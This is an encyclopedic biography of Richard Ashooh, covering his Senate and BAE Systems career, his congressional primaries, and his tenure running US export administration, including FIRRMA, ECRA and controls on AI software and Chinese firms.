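# Richard Ashooh: his career in the defense industry, US export control and the chip-equipment industry

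## Ashooh's career in the Senate, the defense industry and New Hampshire politics

Richard "Rich" Ashooh is a New Hampshire Republican who served as US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2017 to July 2020. He graduated from the University of New Hampshire in 1986 and worked as a US Senate aide into the early 1990s. From about 1994 to September 2015 he worked for a defense electronics business, first under Lockheed and then under BAE Systems. He ran for Congress in 2010 and 2016 and lost the Republican primary both times. He also held two university posts in New Hampshire, as interim executive director of the Rudman Center from September 2015 to March 2016 and as director of economic partnerships for the state's university system until he joined the Commerce Department. After leaving government he went to Lam Research, which makes the machines that build circuits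 on silicon wafers. In October 2025 he was its corporate vice president of global trade and government affairs, according to the Foundation for New Hampshire Community Colleges (*Business Leaders Rich Ashooh and Kevin Powers Join the Foundation*, 2025).

### Export control and investment review

An export control requires a government license to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The controls that Ashooh later administered cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes, administers and enforces these controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), include a list of controlled items. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive US items only under a license.

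Firefighters use thermal-imaging cameras to find people in smoke, and soldiers use them to aim at night. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a controlled model to a rescue-equipment dealer in China must first apply to BIS for a license and state who will use the camera and for what. BIS consults other departments, including Defense, and then refuses the license or grants it, perhaps on condition that the dealer does not resell the camera. If the dealer were on the Entity List, the manufacturer would usually need a license even for ordinary goods.

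A foreign company could also get the technology by buying the manufacturer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies, reviews such foreign investments for risks to national security.

### Senate staff work

Ashooh studied communications and political science and went to work "right out of college" for Warren Rudman, he told New Hampshire Public Radio (NHPR) in *Rich Ashooh On His Run For Congress* (2016). Rudman was a Republican senator from New Hampshire best known for a 1985 law meant to force down the federal deficit. Ashooh spent six years on his staff, according to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH Law Names Rich Ashooh New Rudman Center Director* (2015). The Josiah Bartlett Center, a free-market think tank in the state, says he was also an aide to Gordon Humphrey, New Hampshire's other Republican senator at the time.

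His later biographies give more space to a committee job. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Richard Ashooh*, a profile from his old university, reports that he spent several years as a professional staff member of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. He worked mainly on federal procurement, the rules and practices the government follows when buying goods and services. Rudman sat on that committee, so the two jobs probably overlapped.

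Some of Ashooh's Senate work was related to export control. In his *Opening Statement before the Senate Banking Committee* (2017), he recalled working on transfers of technology, "both illicit and inadvertent", to adversary nations, naming China, the Soviet Union and Iran. The mention of the Soviet Union dates at least part of this work to before the end of 1991. He had reason to emphasize the subject, since he was seeking the Senate's approval for an export-control post, but another biography, *Honorable Richard Ashooh*, also lists technology transfer, after procurement and appropriations. It seems to have been a real part of the job, though a smaller one than procurement.

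In 1992, Rudman helped found the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns against federal deficits. Ashooh became its first state director, as the New Hampshire Union Leader reported in *Rich Ashooh will challenge Rep. Frank Guinta for 1st District* (2016). He continued to raise the deficit in both of his campaigns.

### Lockheed and BAE Systems

Ashooh's financial disclosure, reproduced in ProPublica's *Richard "Rich" Ashooh*, is the best evidence for when he entered the defense industry. It says his company pension began in April 1994 and his BAE retirement savings plan in January 2001. The second date is consistent with the British company BAE's purchase of Lockheed's electronics operation in 2000. The operation specialized in electronic warfare equipment, which detects, jams or deceives an enemy's radar and missiles.

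Ashooh held several positions at BAE, so accounts of his title differ. Aviation Week's *Ashooh Named VP-Legislative Affairs At BAE Systems* reports his move from vice president for public affairs at the electronic-warfare business in Nashua, New Hampshire, to vice president of legislative affairs for BAE Systems North America. The notice is undated, but the company names in it show that it appeared after the 2000 purchase. In 2010 Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election-forecasting newsletter, called him BAE's vice president for government relations, which may be the same job under a looser name. He was still a vice president when the Josiah Bartlett Center elected him chairman, some time after that year's election. By the week he left BAE in September 2015, he was director of strategy and planning, according to the Concord Monitor.

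Aviation Week reported that in the legislative post he would provide "policy direction, management and oversight". After the September 11, 2001 attacks, he also led the company's homeland-security work, which meant finding uses for its technology against new threats. His disclosure describes the last job as strategist for BAE's electronics sector. The accounts describe work in government relations and business strategy, and none mentions him designing equipment or running a production line.

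His biography at the Carsey School of Public Policy says he "contributed to the growth" of the business from $800 million to nearly $5 billion, and calls the business the world leader in electronic warfare. The same figures appear in his official Commerce Department biography and several others, evidently all drawn from one text. The figures are undated and do not separate sales growth from acquisitions, so they are a poor measure of Ashooh's own contribution.

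Ashooh saw export control from the applicant's side during his years in industry. He told the senators in 2017 that after more than two decades in aerospace, he knew the "strictures" of the system well.

### The 2010 primary

Ashooh formed an exploratory committee in late 2009 to run in New Hampshire's 1st Congressional District, which includes Manchester and the seacoast. Carol Shea-Porter, a Democrat, held the seat. He said later that the national debt, chronic deficits and the new health care law drew him into the race. In a candidate survey preserved on Citizens Count's *Rich Ashooh* page, he opposed the "cap and trade" bill on carbon emissions, which he called a thinly disguised energy tax. He argued that free markets would do more for energy production than subsidies.

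Eight Republicans ran. Sabato's Crystal Ball rated Frank Guinta, a former mayor of Manchester, the likely winner, and he won. The Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s official *2010 U.S. House of Representatives Results* gives Guinta 22,237 votes, Sean Mahoney 19,418 and Ashooh 19,376. Ashooh missed second place by 42 votes, which is why local reporters later wrote of a "narrow third". He trailed Guinta by 2,861 votes, or about four percentage points. Guinta beat Shea-Porter in November.

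Between June 2009 and September 2010, Guinta lent that campaign $355,000 from accounts in his parents' names. The loan dates in his agreement with the FEC show that $110,000 of it arrived in the last two weeks before the primary. The FEC put the legal limit on a contribution at the time at $2,400 per election. Guinta's primary rivals had asked about the money during the campaign, according to the Associated Press' *NH GOP Congressman's Political Career Hangs in Balance After FEC Violation*, and for years he denied that it came from his parents. He later argued that he had a rightful share in the family accounts. The FEC's *MUR #6440* records that the commission rejected that argument and voted 6 to 0 to settle the case in 2015, with a $15,000 penalty. Guinta also had to repay the money. It is unclear whether the loans kept Ashooh from winning the nomination, since he would also have had to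 overtake Mahoney.

Ashooh stayed at BAE and remained involved in state politics. He had joined the board of the Josiah Bartlett Center in 2010 and later chaired it. In 2012 he praised the state legislature for overriding the governor's veto of a school-choice scholarship law that the center had supported. When he filed his disclosure in 2017, his campaign still had not repaid the $50,000 he had lent it, and he reported no effort to recover the money.

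### The Rudman Center and the 2016 primary

In September 2015 Ashooh left BAE on a Friday and became interim head of the Rudman Center the following Monday. The center, a public policy institute at the University of New Hampshire's law school, is named after the senator he had worked for and prepares law students for careers in public service. It had lacked a director since March, when John Broderick, a former state chief justice, resigned and said the university had not given him enough support. The university denied this. Ashooh told NHPR (*UNH Law Names Rich Ashooh Interim Director Of Rudman Center*, 2015) that he would focus on short-term academic and fundraising needs and ease the transition to a permanent director.

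The post lasted six months, until March 18, 2016. In the University of New Hampshire's press release, *UNH Names New Rudman Center Director*, Jordan Budd, the law school dean who succeeded him, credited Ashooh with getting students more involved and strengthening the center's focus on public service. Such praise is standard in a press release, but Ashooh did stay on the center's advisory board.

In February, Ashooh told Casey McDermott of NHPR that he was "very close" to running for Congress, and named national security and the federal budget as his priorities (*Ashooh 'Seriously Considering' Another Congressional Run*). He filed his *Statement of Candidacy* (2016) with the FEC on April 4.

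Ashooh wanted to cap the growth of federal spending and change Social Security and Medicare, which he considered unsustainable in their existing form. He told NHPR that he was "not talking about austerity" and that Congress needed members willing to make choices rather than leave them to automatic cuts. He also said that the debt had grown from $17 trillion at his first run to $19 trillion, but it was roughly $13.5 trillion at that first run, in 2010, so it had grown by more than he said. According to Ballotpedia's *Rich Ashooh*, his website also called for a flatter tax code with fewer loopholes and lower taxes on companies and capital gains.

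On security, Ashooh cited his defense background as a qualification and promised a "proactive" policy focused on the Middle East. He told NHPR that the Obama administration had let Russia take the lead in Syria and should have set preconditions before negotiating with Iran over its nuclear program. He also said the administration had turned its attention to the Asia-Pacific region too early, arguing that the region was important but did not pose the kind of threat that the Middle East did. Within about a year, he took a job in which China was among the main concerns.

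Ashooh criticized Guinta more openly as the race went on. When the Union Leader asked about the illegal contributions in April, Ashooh replied that Guinta needed to explain them and that he had no interest in discussing the matter. His announcement video talked about electing people "we trust", which NHPR took as a criticism of Guinta. By the first debate, he was attacking Guinta directly. According to NHPR's *In First Debate, Guinta, Ashooh Spar Over Campaign Finance Violations*, he said the case showed politicians who thought they operated "by a different set of rules", and that Republicans could not hold Hillary Clinton to account unless they were above reproach themselves. Guinta answered that he had apologized, that the issue was settled and that voters cared more about things like the state's opioid crisis. Kelly Ayotte, the state's Republican senator, called on Guinta to step down.

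The primary on September 13 was very close. With 96 percent of the vote reported, Guinta led by 661, and Ashooh conceded the next morning so that the party could prepare for November, as NHPR reported in *Ashooh Concedes to Guinta in 1st CD Race*. The final count widened the gap a little:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Guinta | 26,400 | 46.6% |
| Rich Ashooh | 25,678 | 45.3% |
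| Michael Callis | 2,243 | 4.0% |
| Robert Risley | 1,347 | 2.4% |
| Jamieson Gradert | 1,031 | 1.8% |

Ashooh lost by 722 votes. ElectionStats' *2016 U.S. House Republican Primary* shows that he carried Manchester, where Guinta had been mayor, by 3,951 to 3,424, and his own town of Bedford by almost two to one. Guinta made up the difference in places such as Rochester, Laconia and Derry. Before the vote, Wayne Lesperance, a political scientist at New England College, had warned in the New Hampshire Union Leader that a strong field might split the anti-Guinta vote. The three minor candidates together took 4,621 votes, more than six times the margin, though nobody knows how their supporters would otherwise have voted. In November Guinta lost the seat to Shea-Porter by about 4,900 votes.

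Ashooh had kept some distance from Donald Trump during the race. He told NHPR that his campaign would not be "an echo chamber" for any other campaign, and that he would certainly not vote for Clinton. He did not openly endorse Trump but said he intended to vote for the Republican nominee.

Ashooh next became director of economic partnerships at the University System of New Hampshire, the state's largest provider of higher education, with more than 33,000 students. He had previously served on its board of trustees. According to his disclosure, he was responsible for the system's partnerships with companies and other outside bodies. He held that post in May 2017, when the Trump administration nominated him to the Commerce Department, as McDermott (2017) reported in *Ashooh Tapped for Commerce Role in Trump Administration*.

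## Confirmation in 2017 and his testimony on foreign investment and technology transfer

The White House sent Ashooh's nomination to the Senate on May 25, 2017. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* lists him as the replacement for Kevin Wolf, who had resigned. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, questioned him on July 18 alongside five other nominees, three of them for housing posts.

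*BIS Nominee Ashooh Gets Moment in Spotlight* (2017), a report in the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, called Ashooh "mum on specific policy views". Mike Crapo, the committee's Republican chairman, asked him about export control reform, an Obama administration project that moved less sensitive military goods from the State Department's stricter rules to those of BIS. Ashooh replied that the project had done a lot of good and that "there is more to do", but he named no changes.

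The committee reported his nomination favorably on July 27 (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2017). The voice vote was unanimous, according to Gallo's *Senate Banking Committee Approves Administration's HUD Nominees* (2017). On August 3 the full Senate confirmed him and three other nominees (Congressional Record, 2017). One of them, Mira Ricardel, became under secretary in charge of BIS and so his immediate superior.

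Ashooh almost certainly started in August, although some accounts date his term from September 11. ProPublica's database of administration staff gives August 14. WTTL's *New BIS Leaders Hit Ground Walking, Not Running* (2017) described him and Ricardel as a month into their posts when they met an industry advisory committee on September 12. In March 2018, Ashooh told a House hearing that he had taken the job "approximately 6 months ago", which fits September slightly better, but he was giving a round number.

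### The duties of the office

Ashooh ran five offices within BIS. One dealt with exporters, another with technology transfer and national security controls, and a third with nonproliferation and treaty compliance. The Office of Technology Evaluation surveyed defense suppliers and could compel companies to answer. The Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security dealt with industrial supplies for defense. Ashooh also oversaw the system the government uses to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. A separate assistant secretary ran enforcement.

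BIS processed 34,142 export license applications in fiscal year 2017. The departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications and sometimes disagree with Commerce. Ashooh chaired the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which hears such disputes on appeal.

When Defense wants to refuse a license that Commerce would grant, the case goes first to the Operating Committee, under a procedure that President Clinton set by executive order in 1995. The committee's chair, a Commerce official, hears the departments and then decides alone. If Defense still objects, it can appeal to the Advisory Committee, where officials of assistant-secretary rank from the four departments decide by majority vote. The losing side can appeal again to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. Ashooh therefore had one vote among several on the Advisory Committee and could not impose Commerce's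 view.

He also represented Commerce on CFIUS, which the Treasury chairs. In his *Statement of Richard E. Ashooh* (2018), he told the Banking Committee that he had reviewed almost 100 CFIUS cases by January 2018. Commerce had interests on both sides of such cases. BIS looked for risks in the technology, while SelectUSA, another part of the department, tried to attract foreign investors.

Tariffs also took up much of the bureau's time. After President Trump imposed duties on steel and aluminum in March 2018, BIS had to judge companies' requests for exemptions. Ashooh told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that BIS had 25,045 active steel cases in September (*Statement of Richard Ashooh*, 2018). BIS had hired 15 contractors and borrowed staff from elsewhere in Commerce to help.

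### The opening statement of July 2017

Ashooh began his statement to the Banking Committee with the Pine Tree Riot. Britain had reserved New Hampshire's tallest pines for the masts of the Royal Navy, and in 1772 a crowd in the town of Weare beat a sheriff who had come to enforce the rule. Ashooh compared the pines to modern turbofan engines, since both mattered to the military and to civilian trade. He called the Crown's policy "in effect an export control" and said it had not worked out well for the King.

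The comparison is loose because the Crown kept the trees for its own ships and punished colonists who cut them for use at home, so its policy was closer to a requisition than to an export ban. But the rule did burden colonists for the navy's benefit, much as exporters are burdened when they cannot get a license. Ashooh concluded that Americans had been weighing security against trade in technology since before independence, but he did not argue that controls usually fail.

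His other main point was that commercial firms now lead in areas of technology that the national security establishment once led. This makes BIS's work harder. When the Pentagon pays for a technology, it can classify the work and choose the customers. A company that develops a technology for the civilian market usually wants to sell it worldwide, and may need those sales to pay for the next generation. Ashooh said BIS had to remove the resulting vulnerabilities "while encouraging robust trade in the technology sector".

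At the September meeting with industry he admitted that government agencies "are not good at keeping up with rapidly moving things". He said BIS had been reacting to events abroad and wanted to get ahead of them. WTTL found this vague, and he offered no plan. The industry members had more specific concerns, including controls on intrusion software, reporting rules for encryption and the technical limits for high-performance computers.

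### The 2018 hearings on FIRRMA

In November 2017, members of both parties introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Dianne Feinstein led the effort in the Senate, and Republican Robert Pittenger and Democrat Denny Heck led it in the House. At the time, CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign buyer control of a US business. The sponsors feared that Chinese investors were getting American technology through other kinds of deals.

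Ashooh testified on the bill in the Senate on January 25, 2018, and in the House on March 15. Both times he appeared with Heath Tarbert, the assistant Treasury secretary responsible for CFIUS, and Eric Chewning of the Defense Department. *Evaluating CFIUS* (2018), the House Financial Services Committee's transcript, has the fuller account of their differences.

Tarbert testified that annual CFIUS filings had grown from about 95 to nearly 240 within a decade, and that the share of cases needing a full investigation had risen from about 4 percent in 2007 to nearly 70 percent in 2017. Chewning gave an example of how arbitrary the existing limits on CFIUS's jurisdiction could be. He said a foreign buyer could purchase bare land beside a military base and set up surveillance there without review, but if the land had a lemonade stand on it, the purchase would involve a business and CFIUS might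 have jurisdiction.

Ashooh supported the bill. His former employer had gone through a CFIUS review when a foreign company bought it, and he said he had seen the process from both sides. Filing with CFIUS was voluntary, but the bill would have required it when an investor at least 25 percent owned by a foreign government bought at least 25 percent of a US business. Ashooh thought the threshold was too high because investors could easily structure a deal to stay below it. He asked for a lower one but did not propose a figure.

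He was more cautious about how far the bill should extend CFIUS into technology transfer. He told the House that CFIUS was "very well designed to be a transactional review". It examines who is buying a particular business and what could go wrong. Export controls apply to a technology however it changes hands, including by sale, email or partnership. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national. Ashooh warned that if the two systems overlapped unnecessarily, CFIUS would take on too many cases and duplicate some of the work that export controls already did more comprehensively.

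Pittenger had published an article that morning arguing that export controls alone could not protect the country from harmful foreign investment. He asked the witnesses whether updating those controls would be enough to close the gaps. Ashooh said it would not: "we cannot do it with one authority alone." The two men differed in emphasis but agreed on this point. A foreign owner can cause harm without exporting anything, for instance by gaining a site next to a military base or influence over a military supplier, and export controls do not address that. Ashooh also did not want to delay the bill, and quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that every day of delay added a day of risk.

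Joint ventures, in which two companies set up a shared business, were a harder question. Tarbert defended the part of the bill that would let CFIUS review some of them. He said it covered deals that were "an acquisition by another name", in which a foreign company reproduced overseas a capability of an American firm that it could otherwise have got only by buying the firm. He offered amendments to exclude ventures that another licensing system already handled adequately, which partly addressed Ashooh's worry about duplication.

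### A joint venture under the two systems

Suppose an American maker of thermal cameras forms a joint venture with a Chinese company. The Chinese partner pays for a factory in China, and the American firm supplies designs and sends engineers to train the staff. Nobody buys any part of the American firm, but within a few years the factory can make the firm's cameras.

If the designs are on the control list, the American firm needs a license before it sends them abroad or shows them to a Chinese engineer visiting its plant in the United States. BIS and the other departments can refuse the license or allow the firm to share only its older designs. A CFIUS review would add little, and the firm would have to satisfy two groups of officials, many of them from the same departments.

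Now suppose the firm has invented a new kind of sensor that no entry on the list describes. It can usually send the designs to China without a license, unless the partner is on the Entity List or plans a prohibited use. Before 2018, CFIUS could not review the venture, because no foreign buyer was gaining control of a US business. Under Tarbert's approach, CFIUS could have reviewed it and recommended that the President block it. Ashooh's approach was to put the sensor on the list, so that the control would apply to every American company that made one, and to ordinary sales as well as joint ventures.

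Ashooh's approach covers more transfers, but it works only if BIS acts before the designs leave the country. To add the sensor to the control list, officials must learn of it and then agree with other departments on the technical limits that define it. Ashooh also held that controls work much better when allies adopt them, and getting them to agree takes more time. His remark about slow agencies is a fair argument for Tarbert's side, because CFIUS can act on a single deal without first writing a rule for a whole technology.

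When asked in the House how BIS told important technology from unimportant, Ashooh pointed to its own scientists and engineers and to its technical advisory committees. Those committees bring in experts from industry, "because that is where the new technology is coming from", and officials from Defense and Energy also attend. The committees help BIS hear about new technology early, but they also make it rely partly on companies that may want to sell that technology. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat from New York, raised the concern that too much intervention by CFIUS might drive research abroad. Ashooh answered that the government should keep controls as narrow as possible so that companies could trade everything else freely.

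### What Congress enacted

President Trump signed FIRRMA and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. Congress had dropped the provision that would have let CFIUS review technology transfers through joint ventures abroad, leaving those transfers to export controls.

ECRA gave dual-use controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept the rules in force mostly through emergency powers. The new law also required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes this as an interagency process for creating new controls and regulating the release of the technologies. When a joint venture needs a license for one of these technologies, BIS may require the applicant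 to name anyone with a significant ownership interest in the foreign partner. The camera maker would need a license for its new sensor once BIS had added it to the list, but CFIUS would not review the venture.

FIRRMA did widen CFIUS's powers over investment inside the United States. The committee can now review some purchases of land near military sites. It can also review certain minority stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions. If the Chinese partner bought 15 percent of the camera maker and took a seat on its board, CFIUS could examine the deal. Technologies that the government identifies under ECRA count as critical, so if BIS controls the sensor, it also extends what CFIUS may review.

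The final bill left out the joint-venture provision that Tarbert had defended, which matched Ashooh's view that export controls should handle technology transfer. Tarbert and Pittenger got most of the other powers they wanted, which Ashooh had also supported. It is hard to say how much Ashooh influenced the outcome. He represented Commerce in the negotiations on the bill, according to his biography at PLI, a legal education organization. But technology companies, including IBM, had also opposed the joint-venture provision, and Ashooh had publicly backed the bill while the provision was still in it.

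He had less success with the 25 percent threshold. Congress replaced it with "substantial interest" and let CFIUS define this by regulation, so long as the definition excluded stakes below 10 percent. That allowed a lower threshold, as Ashooh had wanted. But the 2020 regulations kept 25 percent for the investor's stake in the US business and raised the foreign government's required stake in the investor to 49 percent.

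Both laws gave BIS more to do. At the March hearing Gwen Moore, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had asked how many extra staff the bill would require, and none of the witnesses could give a number. In September Ashooh reported that each BIS analyst had handled about 30 CFIUS cases in fiscal year 2017, up from about 17 at the start of the decade. The bureau had asked for four more employees for this work, but it had based the request on the caseload before FIRRMA passed.

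## Decisions on emerging technology, AI and Chinese companies, 2018 to 2020

Section 1758 of ECRA required BIS to find important technologies that its control lists had missed, which was the kind of task Ashooh had wanted for it. His offices were responsible for much of that work. By the time he left in July 2020, BIS had controlled one narrow type of AI software and at most a few dozen other items. It had acted much more forcefully against individual Chinese companies.

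### Section 1758 and the November 2018 notice

Section 1758 covers both emerging and foundational technologies. Emerging technologies are so new that officials have not yet judged their importance to national security. Foundational technologies are mature, and David Hanke (2021) told a congressional commission on China that they had already been downgraded as less sensitive under the export control system, although American firms still had know-how in them that mattered for security.

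A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and the main existing controls do not already cover it. Officials from several departments must then consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. The law gives no formula for weighing these factors. If foreign laboratories already publish the same method, for instance, a US control may reduce American firms' sales without keeping the method from anyone.

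Once the government identifies a technology, it must at least require a license to export it to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under a US arms embargo. BIS's decisions about which technologies to list therefore mattered more to companies with Chinese customers or staff.

Matthew Borman, Ashooh's deputy, signed the notice that opened the process, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). In it, BIS asked the public how to define an emerging technology and which technologies in 14 broad categories mattered to national security. The categories ranged from biotechnology and quantum computing to hypersonic flight. The AI category had 11 entries, including neural networks, computer vision, machine translation, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". Ordinary phones already used some of these. BIS presented the categories as areas to examine rather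 than proposed controls, and it excluded fundamental research.

Companies, academics and others sent 246 responses, according to Emma Rafaelof's *Unfinished Business* (2021), a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Update on U.S. Government Review of "Emerging and Foundational" Technologies*, a notice to clients from the law firm Pillsbury, put the number at about 200.

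BIS officials described the AI part of the review at the bureau's annual conference in July 2019. As Pillsbury summarized it, they were doing three things:

- checking whether existing controls still covered new processors properly
- identifying AI technologies that BIS did not yet control
- identifying very specialized applications of AI that it should control

They also said they were checking whether foreign suppliers already offered each technology. That October, Borman told an advisory committee that the new controls would be "very specific" and not "general categories", as the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2019) reported.

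None of these remarks is known to be Ashooh's. The best-documented statements on AI from this period came from Borman, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and unnamed officials. Ashooh had told Congress in 2018 that controls should be as narrow as possible. The review followed that principle, but the law and industry's advice to BIS also favored narrow controls. The rules he signed are better evidence of his role, though several departments made those decisions together.

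### Controls in force by July 2020

Ashooh signed the bureau's only rule specifically on AI software on December 17, 2019. The rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), took effect on January 6 and covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data.

An analyst who wants to find fuel trucks, for example, starts by marking trucks and other objects in a set of images. The program adjusts the marked trucks to a common scale, color and rotation. It then uses the samples to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to recognizing patterns in images. The trained network searches other images for trucks, whichever way they face. The rule applied only to software designed to train such a network that supported all four steps, so a program that skipped the adjustment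 step needed no license under it.

Exporters needed a license to send qualifying software to any country except Canada, and BIS judged each application on its merits. The only exemption was for US government agencies. BIS placed the software in a temporary category, created in 2012, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The Defense and State departments had to agree to the placement, and the control would lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it or moved the software to a permanent entry. Meanwhile, the government planned to propose the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use items. BIS renewed the control in January 2021. Rafaelof notes that BIS never said whether the software was an "emerging technology" under ECRA.

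Most of the other new controls began in international groups. In May 2019 BIS issued *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019). In June 2020 it added 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, including precursor chemicals and single-use chambers for growing cells. Rafaelof calls these the first set of emerging technologies, although BIS had used the term for the Wassenaar items a year earlier. She also observes that the June items did not seem to come from the 14 categories in the notice. Later in 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce counted controls on more than three dozen emerging technologies, but that total included items added after Ashooh left.

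By July 2020, BIS had not imposed export controls on any foundational technologies. In June 2019, a Commerce official had promised that a notice asking the public how to define them would come in "weeks, not months," but BIS did not issue it until August 2020.

### The dispute over speed and breadth

Rafaelof concluded in her report that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Her main complaint was that nearly three years after ECRA, Commerce still had no finished list of emerging technologies and no clear method for making one. BIS had also made little use of its expert committee on the subject. It gave the committee its new mandate in June 2018, but the members first met in May 2020, two months before Ashooh left. Their meetings had produced no visible result.

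The delay also affected CFIUS, because some deals involving the technologies that BIS identifies require a filing. Without a list, some investors in AI companies had no duty to file. Rafaelof cites research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found just over $17 billion of foreign investment in US AI startups between 2019 and 2020. That figure does not measure how much of the investment carried a risk. CFIUS could still look into unreported deals, and lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2021) that the missing list had not slowed its efforts to catch them.

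Some of the criticism concerns Ashooh's own office. Rafaelof points out that the assistant secretary for export administration could require reports from the expert committee on dual-use technologies and had not commissioned one. Ashooh held that post for almost two years after ECRA passed, but he had a working committee for only about two months, and the Commerce Secretary chose its members. BIS also lacked steady leadership above him. Nazak Nikakhtar stepped down from performing the under secretary's duties in August 2019. The bureau then reported to the department's deputy secretary, whom Borman said the staff were "trying to get up to speed".

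Others thought that moving fast would do more harm. Eric Hirschhorn, who had led BIS under President Obama, told senators in July 2019 that if the United States alone controlled a technology too tightly, research and then production would probably move abroad. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), he also said that officials cannot write a precise rule for a new technology because its uses are not settled, and that a mature technology is usually already on sale in other countries. He recommended waiting until military applications took shape and then controlling those, with allies if possible. No one from the administration testified, and Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, complained that senators could not question the people running the program.

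James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wanted tighter controls on transfers to China but warned against broad ones. In CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, he argued that many AI algorithms were public and AI researchers worked across borders, so closing off American research would slow it and probably help other countries. Lewis suggested restricting know-how and production equipment rather than finished products, and aiming the controls at users tied to China's military and security services. He saw no unacceptable risk in selling graphics processors to commercial buyers in China, though the US government later took a different view of the most advanced chips.

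BIS made a related defense after Ashooh left. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Jeremy Pelter, its acting head, told the commission in September 2021 that he took the criticism "to heart" but would not give up on agreements with allies just to publish controls sooner.

These are good arguments for narrow controls, but they do not fully excuse the delay. BIS could have published its method for choosing technologies without imposing broad controls. It also did not always have to wait for allies. It imposed the control on satellite-image software first and planned to propose it at Wassenaar afterwards. Lewis himself wrote that the search for agreement there should not become an excuse for inaction.

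US controls on AI now center on advanced chips. In November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which requires licenses for chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

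### Decisions on Chinese companies

While the technology list stalled, the government relied more on the Entity List. Ross (2019), in *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, said BIS had added 182 companies to the list since the start of 2017, 49 of them Chinese. Listing a company is quicker because officials do not have to define a technology, but other buyers can still get the same goods. In 2018, Ashooh had put more emphasis on controlling the technology itself.

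The signatures on the main rules give a rough guide to who took formal responsibility:

| Rule | Signed by |
|---|---|
| Notice on emerging technologies, November 2018 | Matthew Borman |
| Listing of Hikvision and 27 others, October 2019 | Richard Ashooh |
| Satellite-image software, January 2020 | Richard Ashooh |
| Foreign direct product rule on Huawei, May 2020 | Wilbur Ross |
| Huawei and technical standards, June 2020 | Richard Ashooh |

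**Hikvision.** In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations over the mass detention and surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019) noted that the companies also included specialists in AI for surveillance, such as SenseTime. Suppliers now needed a license to send the listed organizations anything covered by the EAR. BIS would normally refuse, but it would consider a few kinds of goods case by case, such as protection against chemical or biological agents.

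A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names to the list by majority vote, so Ashooh did not make this decision alone. Commerce chairs the committee, and the rule gives the chair's address as the assistant secretary's office, so he was probably more involved in the decision than his signature alone would show. The published rule does not include a vote count.

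BIS put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019 with 68 affiliates, and added 46 more in August. It issued a temporary license to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers. After the G20 summit that summer, President Trump directed Commerce to license sales to Huawei that posed no threat to national security. Sherrod Brown, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said in July that the administration seemed to be failing to keep security decisions separate from trade, and gave Huawei as an example.

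The listing left a large gap because chip factories abroad could still use American machines and software to make Huawei's chips. BIS moved to close it in May 2020 with *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), which amended the foreign direct product rule. Suppose HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, sends a phone chip design to a factory in Taiwan. The factory etches the chip with equipment based on certain controlled American technology, such as the kind of machines Ashooh's later employer makes. Although the chip contains no American parts, under the amended rule the factory needs a US license to ship it if it knows the chip is going to Huawei. The rule also covered Huawei's own designs made with certain American design software. Factories could deliver chips already in production until mid-September.

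The rule applied to chips that Huawei had designed, so the company could still buy many standard chips designed by other firms. BIS said the change was meant to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's chip supply, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special Direct Product Rule for Huawei* (2020). BIS amended the rule again in August, a month after Ashooh left, in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

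Ross signed the May rule. Ashooh's own part in it is unknown, but his staff were involved, since the official BIS named to answer questions about it worked in the Office of Exporter Services, which reported to him.

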